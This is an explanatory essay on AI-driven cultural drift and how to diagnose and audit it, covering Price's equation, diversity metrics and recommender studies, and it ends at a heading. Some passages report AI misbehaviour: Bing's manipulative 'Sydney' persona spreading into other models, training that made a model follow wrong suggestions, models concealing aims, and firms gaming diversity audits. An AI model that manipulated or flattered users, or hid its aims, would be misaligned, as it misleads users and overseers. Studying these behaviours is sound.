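# Matching remedies to the causes of AI-driven cultural drift

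## What AI-driven cultural drift is and what drives it

Researchers of cultural evolution define culture as information that people pick up from one another and that affects how they behave, such as recipes, slang, songs, table manners and religious beliefs. A *cultural variant* is any idea, style, practice or work that people or machines can copy and that may spread more or less well than its rivals. *Cultural drift* is a lasting change in how common different variants are. AI systems now write, rank and discuss much of what people read, watch and hear. Drift is AI-driven when variants become more common, and stay so, because these systems favor them.

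AI-driven cultural drift has a direction, set by the biases of AI systems, but "drift" also has other meanings. In genetics it means random change that selection doesn't steer, and Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use it that way for culture too in *Machine culture* (2023). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world's cultures have become too few, and selection between them too weak, to keep culture adaptive. He calls this drift in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, and it would continue without AI.

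### Where AI takes part

Culture can evolve only if someone produces variants, the variants pass from one person to another, and people take up some more than others. Brinkmann and colleagues call these steps variation, transmission and selection, and argue that AI is changing all three at once. They compare this to Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China brought new variants, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived interest in classical ideals changed what people selected.

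Their clearest case of AI producing something new comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it improved sharply after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed moves that neither it nor earlier players had used. So drift toward a machine's choices can be an improvement and can even add variety.

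AI is changing how culture is transmitted because chatbots, unlike books, do more than store it. When they answer questions, teach, summarize or correct drafts, they stress some things and leave out others. Brinkmann and colleagues note that models represent languages and communities poorly where training text is scarce, so even a tool that only tidies people's prose could erode a small community's way of writing. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) emphasizes AI's role as a conversation partner. People work out what they value partly by talking to friends, mentors and opponents, and some of those conversations are now with AI companions or debate partners.

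Selection happens at three points. Machines filter what people see. Users decide which machines to use, and their ratings shape how those machines behave. Buyers choose between human and machine work, often based on price.

### How a language model learns and how a feed ranks

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with another question.

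*Post-training*, the later stages of training, turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. Then they have it write several answers to the same request, and human raters, or another model following written rules, choose one. Training shifts the model toward answers like the chosen one. When the model replies to a user, it draws each token from its predicted probabilities, so if post-training puts most of the probability on a few phrasings, users will mostly get those phrasings. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable.

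Some of what a model writes ends up on the web, where developers get training data for later models. After enough rounds, a model's output can narrow to a few kinds of text, which researchers call model collapse. In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues described the evidence for it as preliminary.

A *recommender* is a system that decides which items each user sees and in what order. Some recommenders match the properties of items, so that a person who buys running shoes sees running socks. Others match people: if two users have liked the same films and albums, the system offers one of them a book that the other enjoyed. The social network X published the code for its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and it gives a fair picture of the current type. In the documentation, X describes a system that gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, then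 uses a model based on its language model Grok to predict how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights given to likes and replies can change which posts a feed ranks highest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insult has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both count 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult scores 0.09. If a reply counts 10 and a like still counts 1, the photo scores 0.20 and the insult scores 0.54, so the feed can fill up with insults even if nobody at the company wants them there.

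### Why culture has tended to suit people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the most developed case for worrying about AI-driven cultural drift. It describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power. Its section on culture starts from the observation that every cultural variant so far has needed people to remember it, care enough to repeat it, and survive to pass it on.

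This dependence did people some good. A variant that helped its hosts, such as a craft or a way of settling disputes, tended to spread because the communities that had it did well. The harm a variant could do was limited, because a community that it ruined lost out to its neighbors and the variant died out with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a kind of guardrail, but admit that it was far from perfect because harmful customs could last a long time if they offered some benefit in return. People have also steered culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and the moderation of what gets published.

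Culture still depended on people to spread after the printing press, since a book that nobody reads spreads nothing. AI could in principle take over every human role in the process. The success of a cultural variant would then depend more on how easily AI systems understand it and pass it on, and less on how it affects people. Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger. Even if human taste still decided what spread, machines could generate and test variants faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones.

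The change could begin well before AI systems run any part of culture alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are quicker or more capable, and their work expresses different values than people's unassisted work would have, culture will shift even though people are still involved in all of that work.

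Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* later illustrated the argument with a case from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later some 40,000 people had starved. As far as he knows, nobody believes the prophecy now, because acting on it destroyed the community that believed it.

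Kulveit compares this to disease. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly a successful one can be. This limit does not protect a species that the pathogen infects only occasionally, because the pathogen can die out in that species and survive in others. If culture came to spread mainly among AI systems, humans would be the occasional host, and a belief as ruinous as the prophecy could persist among AI systems after the people it ruined were gone.

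One reader commented that the essay's argument proves too much. Most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa brains, so by the same reasoning world culture should evolve to be as incompatible as possible with the survival of the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another reader asked why world culture would be incompatible with the Xhosa "rather than merely indifferent" to them, since killing them would not help ideas that can spread without them. The same doubt applies to Kulveit's claim about humans in general, because losing a protection does not create a pressure toward harm.

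The objection is logically correct, since "AI can carry culture" does not by itself imply "culture will turn against us". But cultural change that is indifferent to people could still harm them. Customs that suit people came out of a long process that favored such customs, and changes that ignore people are more likely to spoil that fit than to improve it. Kulveit also expects some culture to exploit people. He thinks mass self-destruction is not the most likely outcome, and expects variants that persuade people to pour resources into spreading those same variants through AI. While people own things worth having, there is real pressure to exploit them. Their ownership also limits the exploitation, since a belief that bankrupts its followers loses their support.

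*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the evolution of AI systems rather than of ideas, and its result is similarly mixed. Selection may preserve some behavior that benefits humans, but too little to prevent human decline. Under the model's assumptions, AI's dependence on humans keeps the human population from falling to zero.

The severity of the threat is harder to estimate. Another commenter on the essay observed that social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not the believers prosper, and the consequences do not look existential. This commenter thought mild versions of the threat were likely and gave existential ones a probability of about 0.1, assuming people have AI advisers that serve their intentions. A remedy for the mild versions would be worth having even if that figure is much too high.

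Jedlička (2026) adds a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and his co-authors count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who notice, object and organize. Sahoo would reply that cultural change is especially hard to notice because it alters the preferences people would use to judge it. Neither point rests on measurements. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives Jedlička some support, since it lists dangers that society has slowly learned to recognize: spam, online radicalization and addictive feeds. That took a couple of decades, and it is unclear whether people would notice faster changes in time.

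### The four drivers

A *driver* is a cause of cultural drift that someone could weaken separately from the others. Four matter here.

*Shared quirks* are tastes and habits that many AI models have in common because their developers trained them in similar ways on similar data. For example, three wedding guests might each ask a different company's chatbot for a toast and get the same joke about marriage and the same closing sentiment, even though no ranking system chose the toasts and no company gained from their similarity.

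*Blind selection* occurs when AI ranking, copying and retraining make some variants more common without anyone intending it. Kulveit gives an example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, repeating an eleven-year-old joke from Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AI systems soon cited to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit attributes this to training data, but a system that searches the web could do the same without retraining, and that would also be blind selection.

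*Commercial pressure* pushes firms to make and promote whatever earns the most attention or money. A familiar example is the video thumbnail with a startled face. The platform earns more when people click, its recommender learns that startled faces get clicks, and people who make videos learn to look startled. The platform aims for revenue, and the startled faces are a by-product.

*Goal-directed influence* is an AI system steering culture toward an aim, whether its own or one given to it by a developer, operator or state. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, said that a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the network's owner, was openly visible in earlier versions of X's code. He said such preferences could affect what users see, but he did not show that they had. He also found the newer code less transparent,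 because a learned model now controls the selection. The aim can also be benign, as when a school sets up a chatbot to encourage pupils to read poetry.

A single case can involve more than one of these four causes. Commercial pressure often determines what gets selected, because a firm picks the weights in a recommender's score, and Brinkmann and colleagues observe that business models commonly gear such systems to maximize engagement for profit. Once the weights are set, the ranking can favor styles that nobody at the firm foresaw, so blind selection can operate within a system designed for commercial reasons. Goal-directed influence can act on production, when a developer uses post-training to give a model a political slant, or on selection, when an owner has the feed promote some posts over others. Someone with such a goal can also use other people's commercial motives by paying them to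 produce the content.

A single case of drift can also pass from one driver to another. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed some users a moody, defensive and at times manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the text on which developers trained later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other vendors, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, and that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this. The character spread first because people found it entertaining, and then through retraining that nobody had designed to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues note that the harm was small. But someone who first encountered Sydney in a Llama model would see only a quirk shared across models, with no sign of the copying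 and retraining that had put it there.

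## Working out which driver is at work

Suppose a growing share of the short stories on a website end with the characters reconciling. The AI writing tools people use might tend to produce that ending, the site's recommender might favor it, or readers might have grown fonder of it. Counting the endings would not distinguish these causes, but a remedy that works for one can be useless for another. It helps to find out first whether the change enters when people and machines create stories or when they choose which stories spread, and then to look for the reason.

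### Splitting the change in two

George Price published an equation for evolutionary biology in 1970 that makes this split possible. It compares an older set of items with the newer items that descend from them. Each older item has a value z for some trait and leaves w copies, and Δz is the average difference between the item and its copies. If w̄ is the average number of copies per item, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

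Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection part. The covariance is positive if items with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. E(w × Δz)/w̄ is the transmission part, which covers whatever changes during copying. E means the average over all the older items.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 stories end in reconciliation, so z is 1 for those and 0 for the other 60. People copy the reconciliation stories 1.25 times on average and the others once, which makes 50 copies of reconciliation stories and 60 of the rest. This copying raises the share of reconciliations from 40% to about 45.5% (50 out of 110). An AI tool then rewrites the copies and turns 20% of the other stories, 12 of the 60, into reconciliations, which raises the share to about 56.4% (62 out of 110).

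The equation gives the same answer. The average w is 1.1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, which is 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.06. Dividing by 1.1 gives 5.5 percentage points from selection. Rewriting contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 10.9 points after the same division.

Someone who could stop only one of these should stop the rewriting. That would leave a rise of 5.5 points, while making people copy all stories equally often would leave a rise of 12. The latter is slightly more than 10.9 because, without selection, a larger share of the copies are stories that the tool can still convert.

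The two parts can also pull in opposite directions. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations whose songs became steadily simpler. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they picked teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes. In a third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still got simpler. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical. If AI rewriting makes stories blander while readers reward the odd ones, a regulator who switched off a popularity ranking to reduce the blandness would make stories become bland faster.

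Price's equation is true by definition, so it describes a change that has already happened and can't forecast the next one. It also requires a record of which item came from which. Such a record can exist for reposts or drafts that pass through a writing tool, but a story by a language model descends a little from each of a great many texts. Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "there are no parents at all" when there are too many of them.

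Even a perfect record shows only where the drift arises, not what causes it. People might copy reconciliations more often because the site promotes whatever keeps them reading past the ads, because its ranking model happens to overrate happy endings, or because its owner wants a gentler public. All three would produce the same covariance of 0.06, so telling them apart takes experiments or documents.

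### Studies that separate production from selection

Experimenters can isolate production by removing selection. In a transmission chain, each participant receives the previous participant's version and passes on their own, as in the game of telephone. Every version has exactly one successor, so none can spread by being copied more often than others.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran chains like this for short stories. Each chain had six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each stage, and in others a separate instance of GPT-4 Turbo did. Several other conditions mixed people and AI. All the chains started from the same four prompts. Across all conditions, 333 people contributed and the analysis covered 427 stories. On a diversity measure where 0 would mean that all the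 stories on a prompt were alike, the all-human chains scored 0.53 and the all-AI chains 0.19. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative, giving them 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

Two of the AI chains, which never saw each other's text, both produced a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for losing his daughter. Stories could not outcompete one another in this design, so the narrowness came from how the stories were produced. Putting one person at the planning stage of an otherwise automated chain raised diversity, and the gain survived the AI stages that followed, which suggests planning is a useful place to intervene. But the AI chains used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now, and the diversity gap may be different for current models.

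Selection is easier to isolate on a live platform, where researchers can compare the posts a feed had available with the posts it promoted. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this for 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. A browser extension collected each person's ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition or caring. People's own stated values correlated at +0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with the values that the ranking amplified. So the available posts roughly matched users' values, and the ranking tended to move their feeds away from those values. The study was not a randomized experiment, and the people writing the posts may already have adapted to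 the ranking.

AI selection doesn't always narrow culture. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) compared people's choices with those AI agents made for them. Generic agents made more diverse choices than people did. Agents personalized to each user made choices that were as diverse as people's in topic but less diverse psychologically.

Many experiments let both processes run at once. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, arranged 879 people and many instances of GPT-4o in grids, where each one picked a neighbor's story, elaborated on it and passed it on. All the stories descended from one about a man named John whose cat had his keys. After 25 rounds, John and the cat were still in the human networks' stories, while the AI networks had drifted to celestial themes. The model may have picked cosmic stories from its neighbors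 or added cosmic themes to ordinary ones, and the published averages can't show which. A record of who copied whom would allow the Price split.

### Testing for each driver

Once the change has a location, each driver makes a prediction that the others mostly don't.

| Driver | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quirks | Models from different developers favor the variant even when each works alone, with no ranking | Give the same request to several model families, and to people working without AI |
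| Blind selection | The variant gains where AI ranks it, copies it or retrains on it, though nobody wants it to | Randomize or switch off the ranking; train models with and without AI-written text |
| Commercial pressure | The variant is most common where it earns most | Compare ad-funded services with subscription and non-profit ones |
| Goal-directed influence | The change serves an identifiable aim and continues when nobody rewards it | Remove the reward, then look for documents that state the aim |

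When testing for shared quirks, comparing models with people matters as much as swapping one model for another. An ending that only one model favors is a quirk of that model, and users could avoid it by changing supplier. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked why stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. Examples from people included a massive cloud, energy-sucking aliens and an artist erasing an illusion. Three examples from the model Qwen3 all involved dark matter or something like it drifting across the galaxy.

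The researchers found that more varied AI agents helped preserve diversity. But their mixtures could vary both the model and the persona it adopted, so a clean test would swap the model and keep the persona fixed. Swapping models also cannot show where a quirk came from. To trace the Sydney character to retraining, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before 2023, which should not reproduce the character.

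Ranking tests have a longer history. Twitter kept a randomized control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on an unranked feed, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used it to show that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. But switching a ranking off can miss effects that persist without it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

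Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found that switching off the ranking had little political effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments couldn't determine whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. A null result from switching off the ranking therefore doesn't rule out the ranking as a cause, and people who have never used the ranked feed make better subjects.

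The opposite mistake is to treat a passing reaction as drift. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), showing people less partisan hostility lowered their reported anger by about 5 points during the experiment but had no significant effect afterwards.

Randomizing the order of posts also helps distinguish blind selection from commercial pressure. If thumbnails with startled faces get more clicks even in random order, the platform has a financial reason to promote them. If they get no more clicks than other thumbnails but the usual ranking still places them higher, the cause is more likely an accident of the ranking model.

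Blind selection can also happen during training, where it is easier to measure because researchers can compute how much each training step changed the probability of a given answer. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggested answer. When half the suggestions were right, one training run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and two in three did when 75% or 90% were right. Agreement spread because it often accompanied correct answers, even though it was not itself rewarded. An estimate from Price's equation matched the measured change to within 0.016. A user of the finished model would see only a quirk, so developers should look for traits like this during training.

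Commercial pressure is harder to isolate, because services that earn money differently also attract different people. Subscription services also have a reason to keep users hooked, since bored subscribers cancel, so a non-profit service is a better comparison for an ad-funded one. A better test would give randomly chosen users of one service an ad-free version that ignores revenue when ranking content. Changes in what a platform pays for also provide evidence. If creators abandon the startled face soon after clicks stop earning them money, money was probably sustaining it.

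*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the limit of what testing from outside can show. The researchers ran 323 week-long experiments with automated accounts, most of which first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. Republican accounts then received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. If recommendations simply followed engagement, which is the simplest commercial explanation, public counts of likes, comments, plays and followers should predict that gap. The 48 models built on such counts predicted a much smaller one. This counts against that explanation but does not establish a political aim. The researchers could not determine whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else was responsible.

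Goal-directed influence is the hardest driver to establish, because a determined observer can find an aim in almost any pattern. Persistence without reward is weak evidence on its own, since quirks need no reward either, and the X users went on following activists after the ranking was gone. Stronger evidence is influence that adapts to serve an aim. If an operator wants readers to admire a politician and attacks on a rival stop working, a capable system should switch to another approach, whereas a quirk would keep producing the attacks. A crude intervention, such as a fixed boost for one account, won't adapt, so proof has to come from ranking code, a chatbot's hidden instructions or internal messages. Detecting aims that a model itself conceals requires the specialized tests that alignment researchers have developed.

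### Changing tastes and mixed causes

All of these tests need a baseline, because human culture changes even without AI. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the all-human stories also grew more alike, losing 0.11 in diversity between the draft and the final revision, while the all-AI stories gained 0.024. The human stories were still far more varied at the end, but their convergence shows that it could be a mistake to blame new AI tools when a writing community's work grows more alike. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) proposes that people who see a grid of AI images may form an impression of the average and pick something close to it. If so, the narrowing would come from human choice but could be mistaken for an effect of the AI, since a machine made every image.

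Good baselines are getting harder to find. The story researchers blocked pasting and recorded typing, but still removed 40 of the 467 stories they collected. Some were tales of a dragon and a world without pain that recurred in separate chains, apparently from an outside source. Where no AI-free group exists, researchers can compare against the trend from before the tools arrived. If reconciliations were already becoming more common at the same rate, AI may have added nothing.

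When several causes may be at work, experiments need to vary more than one thing. The story site could randomly assign groups of users to the four combinations of AI rewriting (on or off) and copying (equal or unequal). With the invented numbers, the share of reconciliations would rise by 0 points with neither AI rewriting nor unequal copying, 5.5 and 12 points with one of them alone, and 16.4 points with both. The separate rises add up to 17.5 points, more than the rise with both, because the two processes can replace the same stories. So there is no single correct way to divide the drift between them by percentage, and the useful figure is how far the drift would fall if a particular remedy were introduced and nothing else changed.

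A ban on the rewriting may not leave everything else unchanged. If the site both installed the rewriting tool and tuned its recommender because happy endings sell, commercial pressure drives both parts of the equation. The ban would leave that motive in place, and the site could make up the loss by promoting reconciliations more heavily.

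## Measuring lost variety and auditing for it

Suppose the story site bans its rewriting tool and wants to know a year later whether the ban helped. Counting the stories that end in reconciliation would show how common that ending still was, but not whether the stories had become more varied, because another ending could have replaced it. The site needs an audit to find that out. It has to choose a population and a baseline, draw samples, measure their variety, compare them with what people write unaided, look for the cause of any gap, and repeat the audit later.

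### Choosing what to sample

An auditor could study what a model produces on request, what people publish with its help, or what readers see. These can differ in variety. A model that produces similar outputs has little effect on a site where few writers use it, and readers see little of a varied archive if the recommender shows everyone the same twenty stories.

The baseline depends on that choice. For a model, it can be people's answers to the same request, written without AI. For published writing, it can be an archive from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some parts of culture have no such archive. Hardly anyone recorded how friends used to talk one another through a divorce, so an auditor studying how chatbots have affected that kind of advice can only start measuring now. Archives also become outdated. Stories from 2018 don't mention Covid, so an auditor who compares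 new stories only with old ones may mistake new subjects for an effect of AI.

An auditor should also test several wordings of a question, because a model may answer one narrowly and another more broadly. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings and put each wording to each of 29 models 50 times, collecting 92,800 answers. Auditors should compare samples of the same size, since a larger sample will contain more rare answers.

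### Turning variety into a number

A collection of stories can lose variety in three ways. Some kinds of story can disappear, one kind can crowd out the others, or the kinds can grow more alike. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 measures detect each of these changes. All 21 are calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An auditor can then score how similar any two texts are, with 1 for the same meaning and 0 for unrelated ones.

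*Average pairwise similarity* is the mean of the similarity scores over all pairs. If stories A and B are identical and story C is unrelated to both, the three pairs score 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.33.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. The auditor puts the similarities in a square table with a row and a column for each item, divides every entry by the number of items, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, written λ. These always add up to 1. When items fall into groups that are identical inside and unrelated to one another, the eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the collection. Then:

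Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The sum is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. For the three stories, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. This score is an *effective number*, meaning that the collection is as varied as 1.89 equally common, fully distinct stories. Three unrelated stories would score 3, and three copies of one story would score 1.

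Average similarity and the Vendi score can give very different impressions of the same loss. Suppose a large collection is divided evenly among 16 unrelated plots, and then half of the plots vanish. Average similarity rises from about 0.06 to about 0.13, which looks harmless, while the Vendi score falls from 16 to 8.

Su and colleagues tested such measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which they had built to have a known order of diversity. Mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of average similarity and the most common measure in the field, recovered that order only about half as well as it did on simulated data, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, and graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and scores its structure, did best. No measure responded to only one of the three kinds of loss, so a falling score can't by itself show whether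 plots have vanished or one plot has come to dominate.

The choice of embedding model also changed the results. Mean pairwise distance detected unevenness poorly with one embedding model and well with another. A model built to recognize style could not detect variety in meaning at all. A model trained on very little Yoruba may place unrelated Yoruba proverbs close together, and the audit would then show low variety in a tradition that has plenty. Auditors can reduce this risk by using several embedding models and asking people who know the material to check a sample of pairs.

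Counting distinct words avoids embeddings but can miss a loss of variety, because a model can vary its wording while telling the same story. Texts on many subjects can also share one style. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* measures vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately, and an audit should do the same.

### How much of human writing models reach

A Vendi score measures how varied a collection is, but random gibberish could score well, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares a model's answers directly with people's. It places both in the same embedding space and counts a model answer and a human answer as a match if they lie within a set distance of each other. *Coverage* is the share of human answers that match at least one model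 answer. The *in-boundary rate* is the share of model answers that match at least one human answer.

Their example uses a standard creativity task, thinking of uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, creating a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's ideas are lassoing cattle, creating a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's first idea matches two of the human ones and its second matches another, but none matches the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three ideas match something a person said, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

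Because people don't fully cover one another's ideas either, Yang and colleagues split the human answers into two equal groups and measured how much of one group the other covered. They did this for uses for a rope, lists of ten words as different as possible, and short passages of Harry Potter fan fiction. They tested five open models, each at a low and a high *temperature* (the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words), for a total of ten configurations.

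| Coverage of human answers | Rope uses | Ten words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Average configuration | 35.2% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Best configuration | 62.2% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Equal mix of all ten, same total number of answers | 56.1% | 67.6% | 54.4% |

The models' responses rarely fell outside the range of human ones. Their average in-boundary rates were 94% to 98%, compared with 90% to 93% for people. The shortfall was greatest among the most unusual human responses. Of the 30% of human rope uses that were least like the others, the best configuration reached only 41% as many as other people did, compared with 70% across all rope uses. For the word lists, the figures were 24% and 75%. The fan fiction that the best configuration missed was about twice as likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

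Pooling models helped little. With the total number of answers held fixed, the mix of all ten configurations beat the best single one only on the word lists, and by one percentage point. Even when Yang and colleagues kept every answer, which gave the models ten times as many tries as the people, the pool reached between 79% and 89% of what other people reached. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to restore variety just by adding models, but the test was narrow. The five models were small, are now old, and came from three developers, and half of the configurations used the low temperature, which lowers coverage.

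The fan fiction result is also less certain than the other two. Part of the gap may arise because the models wrote complete stories from a one-line request, while the human passages came from a fan site whose authors were writing for one another. Human and AI judges who checked a sample of the matches also found that 77% of the rope uses were clearly similar, but only 32% of the fan fiction passages had clearly similar events. A passage can count as covered because it also features Hermione at Hogwarts, even if the events are quite different.

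### Finding the cause of a gap

A coverage gap doesn't show which stage of a model's development produced it. To investigate this, Peter and colleagues compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. Post-training narrowed the range of climate solutions in the models' answers. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the larger post-trained models than in the smaller models without post-training. Alternative economic systems and other social or political approaches became rarer. When the researchers applied the same method to poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common after post-training and landlord reform less common.

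This kind of comparison shows which variants become more or less common, which a single diversity score can't do. It is also cheap because it needs no human participants. But the baseline is a model, so the comparison can't detect anything lost before post-training. Peter and colleagues also point out that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training is meant to remove toxic and inaccurate answers.

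Finding causes is harder when the population is everything people publish. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Press coverage is likely to repeat the study's most striking figure, that AI cut the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance here means how widely texts differ in complexity.

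That figure comes from an experiment in which researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. In most cases the polished texts varied less in complexity than the originals, though abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar. The range therefore describes what can happen if a model rewrites every text in a collection, and doesn't mean that people's writing has lost up to half its variety.

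The evidence about published writing comes from monthly trends in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, starting in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, variance declined in all three. It had already been declining in the abstracts, and the decline became steeper. The researchers tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news.

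Even where the test succeeded, it doesn't establish cause, because a change in who was posting could have produced the same pattern if it coincided with the spread of AI. The Reddit result is also fragile because it relies on delays of up to 20 months, with only two years of data after ChatGPT's release.

The experiment shows that AI polishing can make writing more uniform, and the trends show that writing did become more uniform at about the time we would expect if AI were a cause. How much of the change AI caused is still unknown. A useful next step would be to track only the texts that a detector classifies as human. If those are converging too, people may be imitating AI style, as Sourati and colleagues suggest could be happening in news, or the cause may be unrelated to AI. This test would not be conclusive, because the detector they used is less reliable on texts that people and models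 wrote together.

The experiment also found that programs that guess an author's traits from writing style more often attributed the rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. This shift toward particular variants is a different outcome from a fall in variety. An audit should report both, because a remedy could fix one without the other.

### Repeating the audit without inviting gaming

Developers update models often, so one audit soon goes out of date. Once a score has consequences, developers also have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. A firm could turn up the temperature. In the rope task, moving from the low setting to the high one raised average coverage from 21% to 50% and lowered the in-boundary rate from 97% to 92%. Most of that gain was real, but a firm judged only on spread could raise the temperature well past the point where the answers made sense. A firm that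 knew the test questions could also train its model to give varied answers only to those questions.

Auditors can make this harder by keeping the questions and human answers secret, and by measuring quality as well as spread. Keeping a secret core of questions unchanged and replacing the rest each year is better than replacing them all, which would prevent comparisons over time.

### Getting access to recommenders

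Anyone who can pay for answers can audit a chatbot this way. A recommender is harder to audit because its output depends on the user, and only the platform can see all the items it could have shown. Ideally, an auditor would calculate one effective number for the items on offer and another for the items people saw. The auditor would calculate the second both for each person's feed and for all feeds combined, since the two can move in opposite directions.

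Test accounts, like those Ibrahim and colleagues ran on TikTok, are the easiest way to start auditing a platform, because researchers can vary one thing about them and keep the rest the same. But an automated account has no friends and doesn't lose interest in videos as a person would, so its feed may not resemble any real user's.

Donated data solves that problem. Volunteers install a browser extension, as in the study of X by Epstein and colleagues, or send in a copy of their viewing history. But people who volunteer may differ from other users, and a feed does not show most of the items the ranking rejected.

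An experiment run by the platform gives the clearest evidence of cause. Twitter's unranked control group is the best example, but a firm can end such an experiment or withhold the results at any time. Internal records would be the most informative because they can show the rejected items, the scores and who copied whom.

Social media platforms now share less data voluntarily, so researchers who want internal data depend more on the law. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) reports that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later.

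### What European law has produced

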